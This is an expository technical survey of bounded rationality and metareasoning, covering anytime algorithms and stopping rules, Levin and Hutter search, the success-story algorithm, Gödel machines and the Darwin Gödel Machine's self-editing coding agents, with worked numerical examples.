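The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass include the cost of computing in an agent's utility. In their theory of games, each player picks a machine to compute the player's move. The payoff depends on the moves and on the complexity of the machines. Complexity can stand for running time, memory or any other cost of using a machine.

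For the π bet, a machine that takes the safe option immediately scores 10, and one that runs the check and acts on it scores 13. One that first works out whether the check is worthwhile scores 12, because working that out takes off 1 point. Metareasoning is part of what a machine does, so it needs no separate level, and the agent should pick the machine that runs the check without first working out whether to. As with bounded optimality, though, the scores leave out the work of picking the machine. An agent that had to compare the three machines itself would lose points for the comparison.

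Counting these costs can also leave a game with no stable outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual solution is for both players to choose at random. Suppose a machine that randomizes costs slightly more than one that always plays the same move. A player facing a random opponent should then switch to a fixed-move machine, since every move does equally well. But if both players use fixed-move machines, at least one can gain by switching moves. So no two machines are best responses to each other, even though each player has a best response to any particular opponent.

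### Trading utility for information

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Pedro Ortega and colleagues reject metareasoning as a definition of bounded rationality because of the regress, but they don't object to it as a practical technique.

In their alternative, the agent simply tries to maximize its utility and runs out of resources at a moment it did not foresee. To an outside observer, its choice looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and cost, but the agent never calculated one. To describe the compromise, Ortega and colleagues start with the probabilities Q(x) that the agent would choose each option x without deliberating. Deliberation changes these to P(x), and the bounded-rational choice maximizes

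Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility, where U(x) is the utility of option x. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting tendencies, and α sets how much utility the agent gives up for each unit of this change. The solution makes P(x) proportional to Q(x) times e raised to the power αU(x). If α is zero, the agent keeps its starting tendencies. As α grows, it becomes more likely to choose the best option.

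An agent can follow this rule without comparing all its options. It draws an option at random according to Q, accepts it with a probability that rises with its utility, and draws again after a rejection. Suppose there are 100 equally likely options, one with utility 1 and the rest with utility 0. The agent always accepts the good option and accepts a bad one with probability e^(−α).

| α | Chance of choosing the good option | Average number of draws | Net payoff if a draw costs 0.005 | Net payoff if a draw costs 0.02 |
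|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 0.005 | −0.01 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 9.2 | 99% | 99 | 0.495 | −0.99 |

The number of draws depends on the proportion of good options rather than the total number, so a million options would take no longer than a smaller set with the same proportion. This is an advantage over examining every option when the set is very large.

But the last two columns show that the best α depends on the cost of a draw. If a draw costs 0.005, a high α is best, and if it costs 0.02, the agent should accept its first draw. The cost at which the best α changes also depends on the proportion of good options. Setting α well therefore requires the same kind of information as any other metareasoning problem.

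Ortega and colleagues mostly treat α as given. They assume that all the limits on an agent's deliberation, whatever their source, can be summed up in this one number. If α describes the agent in this way, the agent doesn't have to choose it and the regress does not arise. But they also count it as an advantage that the agent can control the difficulty of its search by choosing a suitable α. An agent that chooses α is deciding how much to deliberate, so the regress returns. The method also has a second setting, an upper limit on the utility of the options, which the agent must know to calculate the chance of accepting one.

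The formula also treats the effort of a search as proportional to the logarithm of the average number of draws, so going from 50 draws to 100 adds as much effort as going from one to two. If each draw takes a fixed amount of time or electricity, the effort instead grows in proportion to the number of draws. The theory is therefore better for describing behaviour that resources have limited in some way than for deciding how much of a resource to use.

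### When the work pays for itself

Preparing a rule in advance is worthwhile only if the agent uses it often enough, regardless of who prepares it. If preparation costs D and the rule improves each decision by g, after subtracting any cost of applying it, the total improvement equals the preparation cost after D/g decisions.

Suppose a designer spends 300 to discover that agents facing the π bet should always run the check. An agent that follows this rule earns 13 per bet. That is 3 more than an agent that always takes the safe 10, so the rule recovers the 300 after 100 bets. It is only 1 more than an agent that spends 1 on working out what to do every time and earns 12, so against that agent the rule needs 300 bets. For a single bet, either alternative is far better than paying the designer.

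Callaway and colleagues likewise expect their learned policy to be most useful when an agent faces the same kind of problem repeatedly and each computation takes a lot of time or other resources. The second condition matters because it makes g large. Choosing the right 15-minute simulation can save far more time than choosing the right millisecond calculation.

The calculation assumes that the environment stays the same. Russell and Subramanian assume this explicitly for the mail sorter, whose designer has to know how often letters arrive. Suppose the cost of the check rises from 1 to 9 after 150 bets, when the designer's rule is 150 ahead of always playing safe. An agent that keeps running the check now earns 5 per bet instead of the safe 10, and loses its lead in 30 bets. If there is a fixed chance of such a change after each bet, the average number of bets before it happens is one divided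 by that chance. A rule that costs 300 and gains 3 per bet takes 100 bets to recover its cost, so the chance has to be below 1 per cent, and lower still if the agent keeps using the rule after the change.

Callaway and colleagues trained their tornado policy for 20 cities and 50 simulations, and it still worked well with 10 or 30 cities. A change in the cost of computing could matter more than a change in the number of cities. In their simplest test, they calculated the exact value of each computation and found the weights that best reproduced it. The value of perfect information got the most weight when the cost of computing was very low, but the myopic value got all the weight when the cost was a hundred times as high. An agent that kept the first set of weights after such a rise would probably compute too much.

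The agent can protect itself by testing whether its rule still applies. In the π bet, it can pay 0.5 to find out what the check costs. If it does this before every bet, it gains 2.5 per bet instead of 3, so the designer's 300 takes 120 bets to recover instead of 100. After the change, it loses only 0.5 per bet instead of 5. If it finds out before every tenth bet, it spends 7.50 over the first 150 bets. In the worst case, the cost rises immediately after the agent has found it out, and the agent loses 45 over the next nine bets before it notices. It is still 97.50 ahead. Finding out less often saves money while the cost stays the same but lets mistakes last longer, so the best interval depends on how often the cost changes, which the agent may also have to find out.

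## Anytime algorithms and the cost of checking progress

An agent that tests its rule from time to time has to decide how often to do so. It faces the same decision within a single computation, because it can pause to check its progress before deciding whether to continue. Such checks are most useful with an anytime algorithm, like the one that planned the newspaper company's delivery routes. Anytime algorithms can also be applied to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The algorithm can start with any round trip and keep rearranging parts of it to make it shorter, so the agent always has a complete trip to use.

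Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy developed anytime algorithms in the 1980s, while Eric Horvitz developed nearly the same idea under the name "flexible computation". *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* defines them as "algorithms that return some answer for any allocation of time". In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) also require the answers to improve with time, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

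Dean and Boddy also introduced the performance profile, a table or curve that gives the expected quality of an anytime algorithm's answer after a given running time. Horvitz's version gives the probability of each level of quality, which matters if the algorithm does well on some problems and badly on others. Designers usually make a profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the results.

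### The simplest stopping rule

The agent's payoff U depends on the quality q of its answer and the time t at which it acts. In the simplest case,

U(q, t) = value of quality q − cost of waiting until t

Running the algorithm for one more interval changes the payoff by the expected gain in value minus the cost of the extra delay, so the simplest rule is to stop when the expected gain over the next interval falls below that cost. Suppose successive seconds add 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the value of the answer, and each second of delay costs 4. The agent should stop after two seconds, with a payoff of 16 − 8 = 8, because the third second would add only 3.

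This rule uses a myopic estimate. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if applying it takes negligible time and if, once another interval isn't worth the delay, no later one will be. The second condition holds if the gains keep shrinking and each further delay does at least as much harm as the last. If it fails, the rule can stop too early, as in the earlier problem with two hidden bits. The first condition leaves out the time spent on metareasoning, so the theorem doesn't resolve the regress.

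An agent with a performance profile can avoid stopping too early by calculating the expected payoff of every possible running time in advance and choosing the best. This works well if the algorithm makes similar progress on every problem.

### What a check is worth

Suppose instead that an algorithm adds 8 units of quality per second for three seconds on half of all problems, and adds nothing on the other half. Each second of delay subtracts 3 units, and the agent can't tell in advance which kind of problem it has. The average gain is 4 units a second, so the best fixed running time is three seconds, for an average net gain of 12 − 9 = 3 units. With that running time, the agent gains 15 units on the problems where the algorithm makes progress and loses 9 on the rest.

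An agent that checks its progress after one second can finish the good problems, gaining 15 on each, and quit the hopeless ones, losing only 3 on each. Its average payoff is 6 minus the cost of the check, or monitoring cost, so checking is worthwhile if that cost is less than 3. Checking after two seconds instead would average only 4.5 minus the monitoring cost, because the agent would lose 6 on each hopeless problem.

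| Price of a check | Run for three seconds without checking | Check once, after one second | Check after every second until the decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the last column, the agent is assumed to check the good problems again after two seconds, though it learns nothing new from doing so. If the penalty for each check is between 2 and 3, checking once is worthwhile, but checking every second is worse than not checking at all.

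Better information is not always worth its cost. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *StopLoss* that the most accurate of their monitors for AI coding agents raised the cost per solved task by about a third, because its checks cost more than the work they saved.

### Choosing when to look

Hansen and Zilberstein's method finds both the best time to stop and the best times to check. It needs four inputs:

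- the longest time the algorithm may run
- the payoff U(q, t) for acting at time t on an answer of quality q
- the price C of a check
- a dynamic performance profile, Pr(q′ | q, r), which gives the probability that an answer of quality q will have quality q′ after r more seconds

At each check, the agent chooses how much longer to run the algorithm and whether to check again afterwards or simply act. Let V(q, t) be the expected payoff of the best plan from that point. The two kinds of plan have these values:

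run for r seconds, then act: Σ Pr(q′ | q, r) U(q′, t + r)

run for r seconds, then check: Σ Pr(q′ | q, r) V(q′, t + r) − C

The sums run over every quality q′ the answer might have by then. V(q, t) is the highest value that either formula gives for any choice of r, and setting r to zero in the first formula means acting immediately. Since V appears on both sides, the method computes it by dynamic programming, starting at the longest allowed running time, where the agent can only act, and working backwards.

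In the example, with a deduction of 1 per check, it gives the following policy table. The payoffs account for all the delay since the start, but not the deductions for earlier checks.

| Seconds so far | Quality | Best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Run for one second, then check | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | Stop | −3 |
| 1 | 8 | Run for two seconds, then act without checking | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | Stop | −6 |
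| 2 | 16 | Run for one second, then act without checking | 15 |

The 5 in the top row is half of 15 plus half of −3, minus 1 for the check. An agent that follows the table from the start never reaches the bottom two rows, but the method calculates them anyway. If a check subtracted 4 instead of 1, the best choice in the top row would be three seconds without a check, for a payoff of 3.

The method can also show that an algorithm is worth starting only because the agent can check its progress. Suppose delay costs 5 a second. An agent following the simple stopping rule never starts, because the first second adds only 4 on average. Running for any fixed time also loses on average. But an agent that checks after one second gains 9 on the good problems and loses 5 on the hopeless ones, for an average gain of 2 before the cost of the check. It should start if the check costs less than 2.

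Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the policy is optimal if the current quality contains everything the agent could use to predict further progress. That condition doesn't quite hold in the example, where a quality of 0 means even odds at the start but a hopeless problem one second later. The predictions in the table above therefore depend on running time as well as quality.

A designer who ignored the running time would get a misleading profile. For each pair of one good and one hopeless problem, the records would contain four seconds that began at quality 0, and the answer would improve in only one of them. The profile would predict an average gain of 2 for a second that costs 3, so an agent using the simple stopping rule would never start.

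### Where the work went

A designer can calculate the whole policy before the agent has a problem to solve and store it in a table, which Horvitz called compiling the metareasoning. With 20 levels of quality and 100 time steps, the calculation takes about 40,000 operations if checking takes no time, and a few million if the method also has to choose when to check. During a run, the agent only has to look up its current situation in the table. Burns, Ruml and Do (2013) describe this lookup as "essentially free" in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters*.

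C therefore includes the work of finding out the current quality, but not of deciding what to do about it. The agent never considers whether to consult the table, so no higher level of deliberation arises during the run. Most of the remaining work is building the profile. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that a designer often has to solve more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks. The designer has to start again if the algorithm, the type of problem or the computer changes.

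### Measuring progress

Judging the quality of an answer can be difficult too. A round trip of length 260 through a set of cities is nearly perfect if the shortest possible trip has length 250, but very poor if the shortest has length 100. The agent doesn't know the shortest length until it has solved the problem, so it has to rely on an estimate.

Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, trained a neural network to make such estimates for optimization problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. A standard program for these problems tracks the best answer it has found and a limit on how good any answer could be, and stops when the two are close enough. In one power-line switching problem, the program found the best answer after about 57 seconds but took nearly 120 to prove it was the best. The network estimates how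 far the current answer is from the best one, so the program can stop without a proof. On six families of problems, this cut solving time by more than 60 per cent, with a guarantee that the answer would be within 0.1 per cent of the best in at least 95 per cent of cases.

Unreliable estimates make frequent checks risky, even if checking takes no time. Suppose each check has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the program too early, independently of the others. After 100 checks, the chance of at least one early stop is 63 per cent. Clarke and Stellato's program can make hundreds of checks on one problem, so they set its stopping threshold using the results of complete runs. With 99 practice problems, for example, they would choose the loosest threshold at which at least 95 runs end with a good enough answer. A new problem then has at least a 95 per cent chance of getting a good enough answer,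 if it comes from the same distribution as the practice problems.

### When the profile is wrong

In the earlier example, suppose the problems that look hopeless are only slow, adding nothing in the first second and then 8 in each of the next three. An agent with the old policy table still quits them after one second and averages 5. If it ran every problem for four seconds without checking, it would average 12. The agent will not discover this by following the table, because it always quits before the slow problems start to improve.

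The designer can reduce such errors by making the predictions depend on features of the problem, as Conitzer and Sandholm suggest, but this requires knowing which features matter. Burns and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tested Hansen and Zilberstein's method on puzzles and route planning, where agents had to balance the time spent searching for a plan against the cost of the plan. The method did well in some tests where time was very valuable, but in most types of problem it did poorly over a range of settings. These were roughly the settings where the estimated profile did worse than a perfect one, and Burns and colleagues suspected that 1,000 training problems had been too few.

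Burns and colleagues got better results overall from a simpler use of the training problems. They took an ordinary search program with one setting, which controls how directly it heads for the goal, and chose the best of eight values for each balance of time and cost. One disadvantage of monitoring is that it only lets the agent choose when to stop. The anytime algorithm produces the same series of answers whether or not the agent is in a hurry, so it may waste time on answers the agent will never use.

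They also tested Bugsy, a program that considers the value of time at every step of its search and needs no training. It often did as well as the trained methods. But on a map from a video game, the search steps were so quick that this extra work outweighed its benefit. Bugsy examined about as many positions as a simple fast search but took longer on almost every problem.

An even simpler rule, proposed by Shekhar and Dutta in 1989, needs no profile and still comes with a guarantee. It is for agents that want to minimize the total time spent finding a plan and carrying it out. In one version, the agent stops searching once it has searched for as long as its current plan would take. If plans never get worse as the search continues, the total time is at most twice the best possible. Suppose the agent has searched for 10 minutes and has a plan that takes 10 minutes, for a total of 20. If it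 had stopped earlier, its plan would have taken at least 10 minutes, and if it stopped later, it would have searched for more than 10 minutes, so no other stopping time could bring the total below 10. Burns and colleagues found that Hansen and Zilberstein's policy did better than this kind of rule in a small experiment, but that policy's optimality depends on having the right profile.

### Predicting progress during the run

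In 2018, Svegliato and colleagues replaced the profile with predictions that the agent makes while it works on each problem:

1. Every tenth of a second, record the quality of the current answer.
2. Fit a curve to all the qualities recorded so far, using a shape that flattens out over time.
3. Extend the curve to predict the quality at each later moment.
4. Stop if no later moment has a higher predicted payoff than acting now.

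They also tested a myopic version that looks only at the next moment. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best possible payoff on travelling salesman problems, averaged over 50 problems of each size.

| Cities | Predictions during the run | Profile made in advance | Myopic, predictions during the run | Myopic, profile made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 14.3% | 33.8% |
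| 60 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 19.9% | 46.5% |
| 70 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 29.2% | 54.4% |
| 80 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 35.5% | 57.5% |
| 90 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 37.4% | 55.6% |

Looking further ahead helped much more than predicting during the run. The new method had a larger advantage in simulations of a robot planning safe routes, where it scored 87 to 88 on three maps while the policy with a profile scored 56 to 79. Even the myopic version beat that policy on every map.

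These results don't contradict Hansen and Zilberstein's proof, which assumes that the profile is exact. Svegliato and colleagues attribute the difference to inaccuracies in the profile, which averages over many problems, sorts quality and time into coarse bins, and reflects the computing conditions when the designer made it.

The experiments are less informative about monitoring cost. The program that fitted the curves ran in parallel with the anytime algorithm, so it did not slow the algorithm down. On a shared processor, fitting a curve ten times a second would take some of the algorithm's time, and the agent would again have to decide how often to check. The designer still has to choose the shape of the curve. In the example with slow problems, the record after one second is flat, so a curve fitted to it would probably predict no improvement and the agent would quit too early.

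### Robots and language models

A robot that plans while it moves gets some information about its progress with almost no extra computation. In *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026) studied robots that carry out one short plan while computing the next. Committing to a longer plan gives the robot more time to compute but delays its reaction to surprises. The researchers trained a policy to choose the plan's length using statistics that the planner already produces, such as how far nearby objects are from their predicted positions. Delay needs no separate penalty in this setting, because a robot that computes for too long performs worse.

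Among the fixed lengths in 300 navigation trials, five steps reached the goal most often and one step earned the highest total reward. The learned policy did better than both on both measures.

Language models that reason in writing before they answer resemble anytime algorithms, since a user can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) summarizes a model's performance profile by its average quality over a range of token budgets, or limits on how much text it may generate. If two models do equally well with the largest budget, the one that reaches good answers sooner scores higher.

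But a model that does well when it finishes reasoning may not do well when a user interrupts it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found that even leading models could fail unpredictably. Some continued their reasoning inside the final answer, while others stopped reasoning under time pressure and answered wrongly. Training can help. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that varies the thinking budget at random during training, so that a model learns to give good answers at many stopping points. The resulting models did better than those trained with a standard method, whether they stopped early or used the full budget.

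## Programs that reason about their own running time

Hansen and Zilberstein's agent looked up its decisions in a table a designer had calculated beforehand, and Svegliato and colleagues ran their predictions in parallel with the algorithm they were monitoring. In both cases, part of the metareasoning did not count toward the agent's deliberation time. Other designs count all computation toward a single total, including the computation used to decide what to compute.

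### A fixed share for every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that never has to decide which computation is worth running. It works on problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method runs all possible programs at once, checks everything they output, and stops at the first correct solution. According to Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, a program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves the share. If a program of length l solves the problem, the search takes at most

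2^l × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer)

In a simpler version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, the first program on a list gets every second step, the next gets every second step of those that remain, and so on. The steps go to programs 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Suppose only the first three programs solve the problem:

| Program | Steps needed, including the check | Share of steps | Finishes at step |
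|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/2 | 199 |
| 2 | 30 | 1/4 | 118 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/8 | 76 |

The search ends at step 76. Program 3 alone would have needed only ten steps, so the search wastes 66, but it uses no steps to work out which program to run. The search has no meta level while it runs, because the shares are fixed in advance.

The waste grows quickly with the length of the program. If a 20-bit program solves a problem in one second, Levin's bound is about 12 days. For a 100-bit program that takes the same time, the bound is far longer than the age of the universe.

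Levin search can still work when the right instructions make the solution short. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) reports a test in a maze with 952 open squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was blocked. After about 97 million steps, the search found a four-instruction program that followed the shortest path to the goal. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, needed only about 695,000 steps when given the agent's exact position, but found no path in a billion steps without that information. The researchers had helped Levin search by choosing instructions that suit mazes, such as going forward until there is an opening on the left.

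### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's method multiplies a program's running time by an enormous factor. Hutter's algorithm reduces this factor to 5 by looking for proofs about programs before running them for long. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that gives the right answers, and divides its time in fixed proportions:

- It spends 10 per cent on going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program always gives the right answer within some time limit.
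- It spends another 10 per cent on calculating these time limits for the input it has to deal with.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent on running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on.

Take any program p that has such a proof, and let t(x) be its proven time limit on input x. Hutter's algorithm then finishes within

5 t(x) + d × (the time to calculate t(x)) + c

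where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 arises because running programs for doubling periods wastes at most a factor of four, and this part of the algorithm gets only 80 per cent of the time.

The constants make the algorithm impractical. If the proof about p is L bits long, c is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a factor that grows with the square of L. For a proof of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters, 40 × 2^(L+1) alone is about 10^32 steps, which would take a machine running a billion steps a second about three million billion years. The other constant, d, doubles with each extra bit in p or in the program that calculates p's time limit.

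Hutter can bring the factor of 5 close to 4 by giving less time to the proofs and time limits, but then d and c grow. These constants don't depend on input size, so they would become unimportant for large enough inputs. But no input anybody needs to process is anywhere near large enough.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber and colleagues' success-story algorithm is for a learner that changes its own behaviour over a single lifetime, measured by a clock that never resets. Working out a change is itself an action, so it uses up part of that lifetime. This includes any statistical analysis the learner uses to decide on a change: "While this analysis is running, time is running, too".

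Before it makes a change, the learner records the time and its total reward so far, and it saves whatever it is about to alter. It later checks whether reward has come in faster since the latest change than since the one before. If not, it undoes the latest change and repeats the test on the one before. Let v(s) be the reward earned since time s, divided by the time that has passed since then. If the learner made one change at time a and another at a later time b, both survive only if

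v(0) < v(a) < v(b)

Suppose a learner makes change A at second 100, when it has earned 10 in total, and starts to work out change B at second 200, when it has earned 30 in total. It checks both changes at seconds 250 and 300.

| Time of check | Total reward | Rate since birth | Rate since A | Rate since B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 42 | 0.168 | 0.213 | 0.240 | Keep both |
| 300 | 47 | 0.157 | 0.185 | 0.170 | Undo B, keep A |

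B looks good at first, perhaps because it suits a task that soon ends, but by second 300 its rate has fallen below A's. The learner therefore goes back to behaving as it did before B.

Counting the time spent learning can change the result. Suppose working out B took 20 seconds, during which the learner earned nothing. Without those seconds, B would have earned 17 in 80 seconds, or 0.2125 a second. That is more than the 0.2 a second the learner earned between A and B, so B would have survived.

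Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a series of increasingly difficult maze problems. The learner used Levin search and, after each success, gave a larger share of time to programs similar to the one that had worked. It needed 873,000 steps for the whole series with the success-story algorithm and 1.82 million without it. The learner kept 63 changes to its probabilities with the algorithm and 996 without it. Many of the changes fitted earlier goals so closely that they slowed the search for later ones.

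In another experiment, the learner's instructions for changing its behaviour were part of that behaviour, with no separate level for learning to learn, so it could also change how often it used them. It began with simple sums and, after about 100 million attempts, could calculate (x + y − z)^8 almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that a random search would have needed about 10^17 attempts. The learner soon began to modify itself much more often, then less often near the end, when there was little left to learn.

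However, the algorithm evaluates changes using only the learner's single lifetime. If tasks become harder just after a good change, the reward rate falls and the learner may undo the change. It may also keep a useless change because the tasks became easier. Schmidhuber and colleagues offer no guarantee about how fast the learner will improve.

### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm has to try a change to find out whether it pays. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines*, makes a change only after proving that it will pay. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements could refer to themselves. The machine starts with one program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs, and it may rewrite either of them. It also starts with axioms that describe:

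- its hardware, including what each instruction does and costs
- what its designers assume about the environment and its rewards
- its own initial software, including the program that searches for proofs
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- its utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life

Before it runs a rewrite, the machine must prove that

U(switch to the new program at time t) > U(keep running the present program at time t)

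The theorem refers to a particular time t because the machine needs time to check the proof and make the switch, and the proof is useless if t has already passed.

The present program includes the search for proofs, so the value of keeping it includes the value of any better rewrite the search would find later. Suppose a machine will run for 1,000 seconds. Its first method of acting would earn 2 units of reward a second with the whole processor, but the search takes half, so it earns 1. After 600 seconds, the machine considers a rewrite that would end the search and earn 3 a second, or 1,200 over the remaining 400 seconds. If the search would find nothing better, waiting can only delay this gain, so the theorem is true. But suppose the search would find a program that earns 5 a second after another 100 seconds. Keeping the present program would then earn 100 during those 100 seconds and 1,500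 over the last 300, for a total of 1,600, so the theorem is false and the machine should go on searching.

Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for the search to find another. This conclusion depends on the consistency of the axioms, and the comparison covers only the rewrites that this search would find. Lipman's fixed point, by contrast, includes every decision procedure in the model.

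In Mongin's firm, the cost of deliberating at one level was counted only at the next. The Gödel machine's utility function instead accounts for the time taken by all its computation, and its axioms describe its search for rewrites of its own program. A rewrite may also change how the machine finds later rewrites, so a proof that the first is worth making must account for the later ones. The machine therefore doesn't need a second proof that it has become better at improving itself. This is why Schmidhuber writes that all the meta-levels are "collapsed into one".

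### What the proof leaves out

The theorem justifies switching programs, but not the search that led to the switch. In the example, the machine earns 600 before the switch and 1,200 after it, for a total of 1,800, but it would have earned 2,000 if it had never searched. The proof is still correct, because after 600 seconds the machine can't recover the reward it lost by searching. To earn more than 2,000, it would have had to find the rewrite within the first 500 seconds.

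The machine could find a proof that it should search less, but it would have to search for that proof too. Its designer chooses how much time it initially spends searching, and the theorem does not show that this choice is good.

Schmidhuber's first version of the search is a form of Levin search, so it can be extremely slow. He estimates that the fixed searches in Levin's and Hutter's methods typically slow them down by much more than a factor of 10^1000. A Gödel machine can remove such a slowdown by rewriting its search, but it must find the first proof with the slow search.

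Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value can't be proved from its axioms. A machine with a limited life must also ignore improvements that it can't prove useful in time. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about unprovable improvements either. But people often adopt a new method because it has worked well in trials, without proof that it will keep working.

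The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms. If the designers assume that a certain input always brings a reward and it stops bringing one, the machine can validly prove from that false axiom that a harmful rewrite is useful. Designers who are unsure how the environment behaves can include probabilities in the axioms, which helps as long as the axioms allow for what actually happens.

### Replacing proof with testing

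*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to prove that a change to an AI system will help before making it, because such a proof is usually impossible. This is partly for lack of suitable axioms. For example, a new tool might help one language model and hinder another, and no known set of axioms predicts which.

Their system starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits its own code, but the language model stays the same. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can be the starting point for the next change, with a probability proportional to

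1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is its score, as a fraction of the tasks, and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four such descendants gets a weight of 0.10, while an untried agent that scores 30 per cent gets 0.12. The system can therefore return to a weaker agent whose possibilities it hasn't yet explored.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems; the first agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also compared the system with simpler versions on a smaller set of Polyglot tasks.

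| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Estimated cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | $22,000 |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | $10,000 |
| Always changes the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | $10,000 |
| Always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

Letting the agents improve the way they make changes seems to help, since the full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench than the version in which the first agent made every change. But the full system also cost more than twice as much. The simpler version's progress had slowed well before the end, so more money might not have closed the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how the two versions would perform on the same budget.

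Testing accounts for much of the expense. Trying one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, and a full run takes two weeks. To save money, the system tests each new agent on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it passes, and on another 140 if it is among the best. These rules are a form of metareasoning, but people wrote them, and the agents cannot change them or the rule for choosing which agent to modify.

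The system therefore brings back the separate levels that the Gödel machine was meant to remove. Its score also leaves out the cost of the search. Whether the $22,000 is worth spending depends on how people use the result. If each extra solved task is worth $10 and the new agent solves 30 more tasks in every hundred, the improvement pays for itself after about 7,300 tasks. It takes longer if the new agent costs more to run, and Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents generally did cost more.

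The benefit may not always carry over to other models. Zhang and colleagues developed their SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the developed agent scored 59.5 per cent and the original agent 19 per cent. But the agent they developed for Polyglot with o3-mini scored little higher than the original when they switched to either Claude model, for example 36.8 per cent against 35.6.

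Later systems have changed parts of this design without restoring the proof requirement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is. The success-story algorithm similarly credits a change with all later reward, including reward from later changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. This lets the system improve more of its metareasoning, but a trial still shows only how well a change worked on the tasks tested.

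### Interpreters that add a level on request

Programming languages offer a different way to handle an endless series of levels. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Brian Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, introduced languages in which a program can examine and change how its interpreter runs it. The interpreter for Smith's language, 3-LISP, is also a 3-LISP program, so it needs its own interpreter, which needs another, and so on. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, call this series of interpreters the reflective tower.

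A computer doesn't have to run the whole tower, because nearly all of its levels do the same routine work. In *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, des Rivières (1983) calls a level boring if it only runs the interpreter's standard code. An ordinary program needs one interpreter, and every level above that is boring. If the program adds its own code to the interpreter, for example to define a command that stops a calculation early, the computer needs a second interpreter to run that code.

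The simplest method is to assume that one interpreter is enough. If the program needs another, the computer starts again with an extra level. This gives the right result for any program that needs only finitely many levels. Starting again wastes the work already done, so des Rivières also describes a more efficient method that moves between levels as needed.

An agent built this way could use the higher levels only when it had a reason to. The language lets the agent reason about a computation but doesn't calculate whether doing so is worth the time, so the programmer still has to write a rule for when to use another level.

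### Agents that learn which methods to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and learns which ways of deciding to trust. They call each way of deciding a hypothesis. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

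1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommends. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The first condition stops the agent from simply making high estimates, and the second stops it from ignoring a good hypothesis forever.

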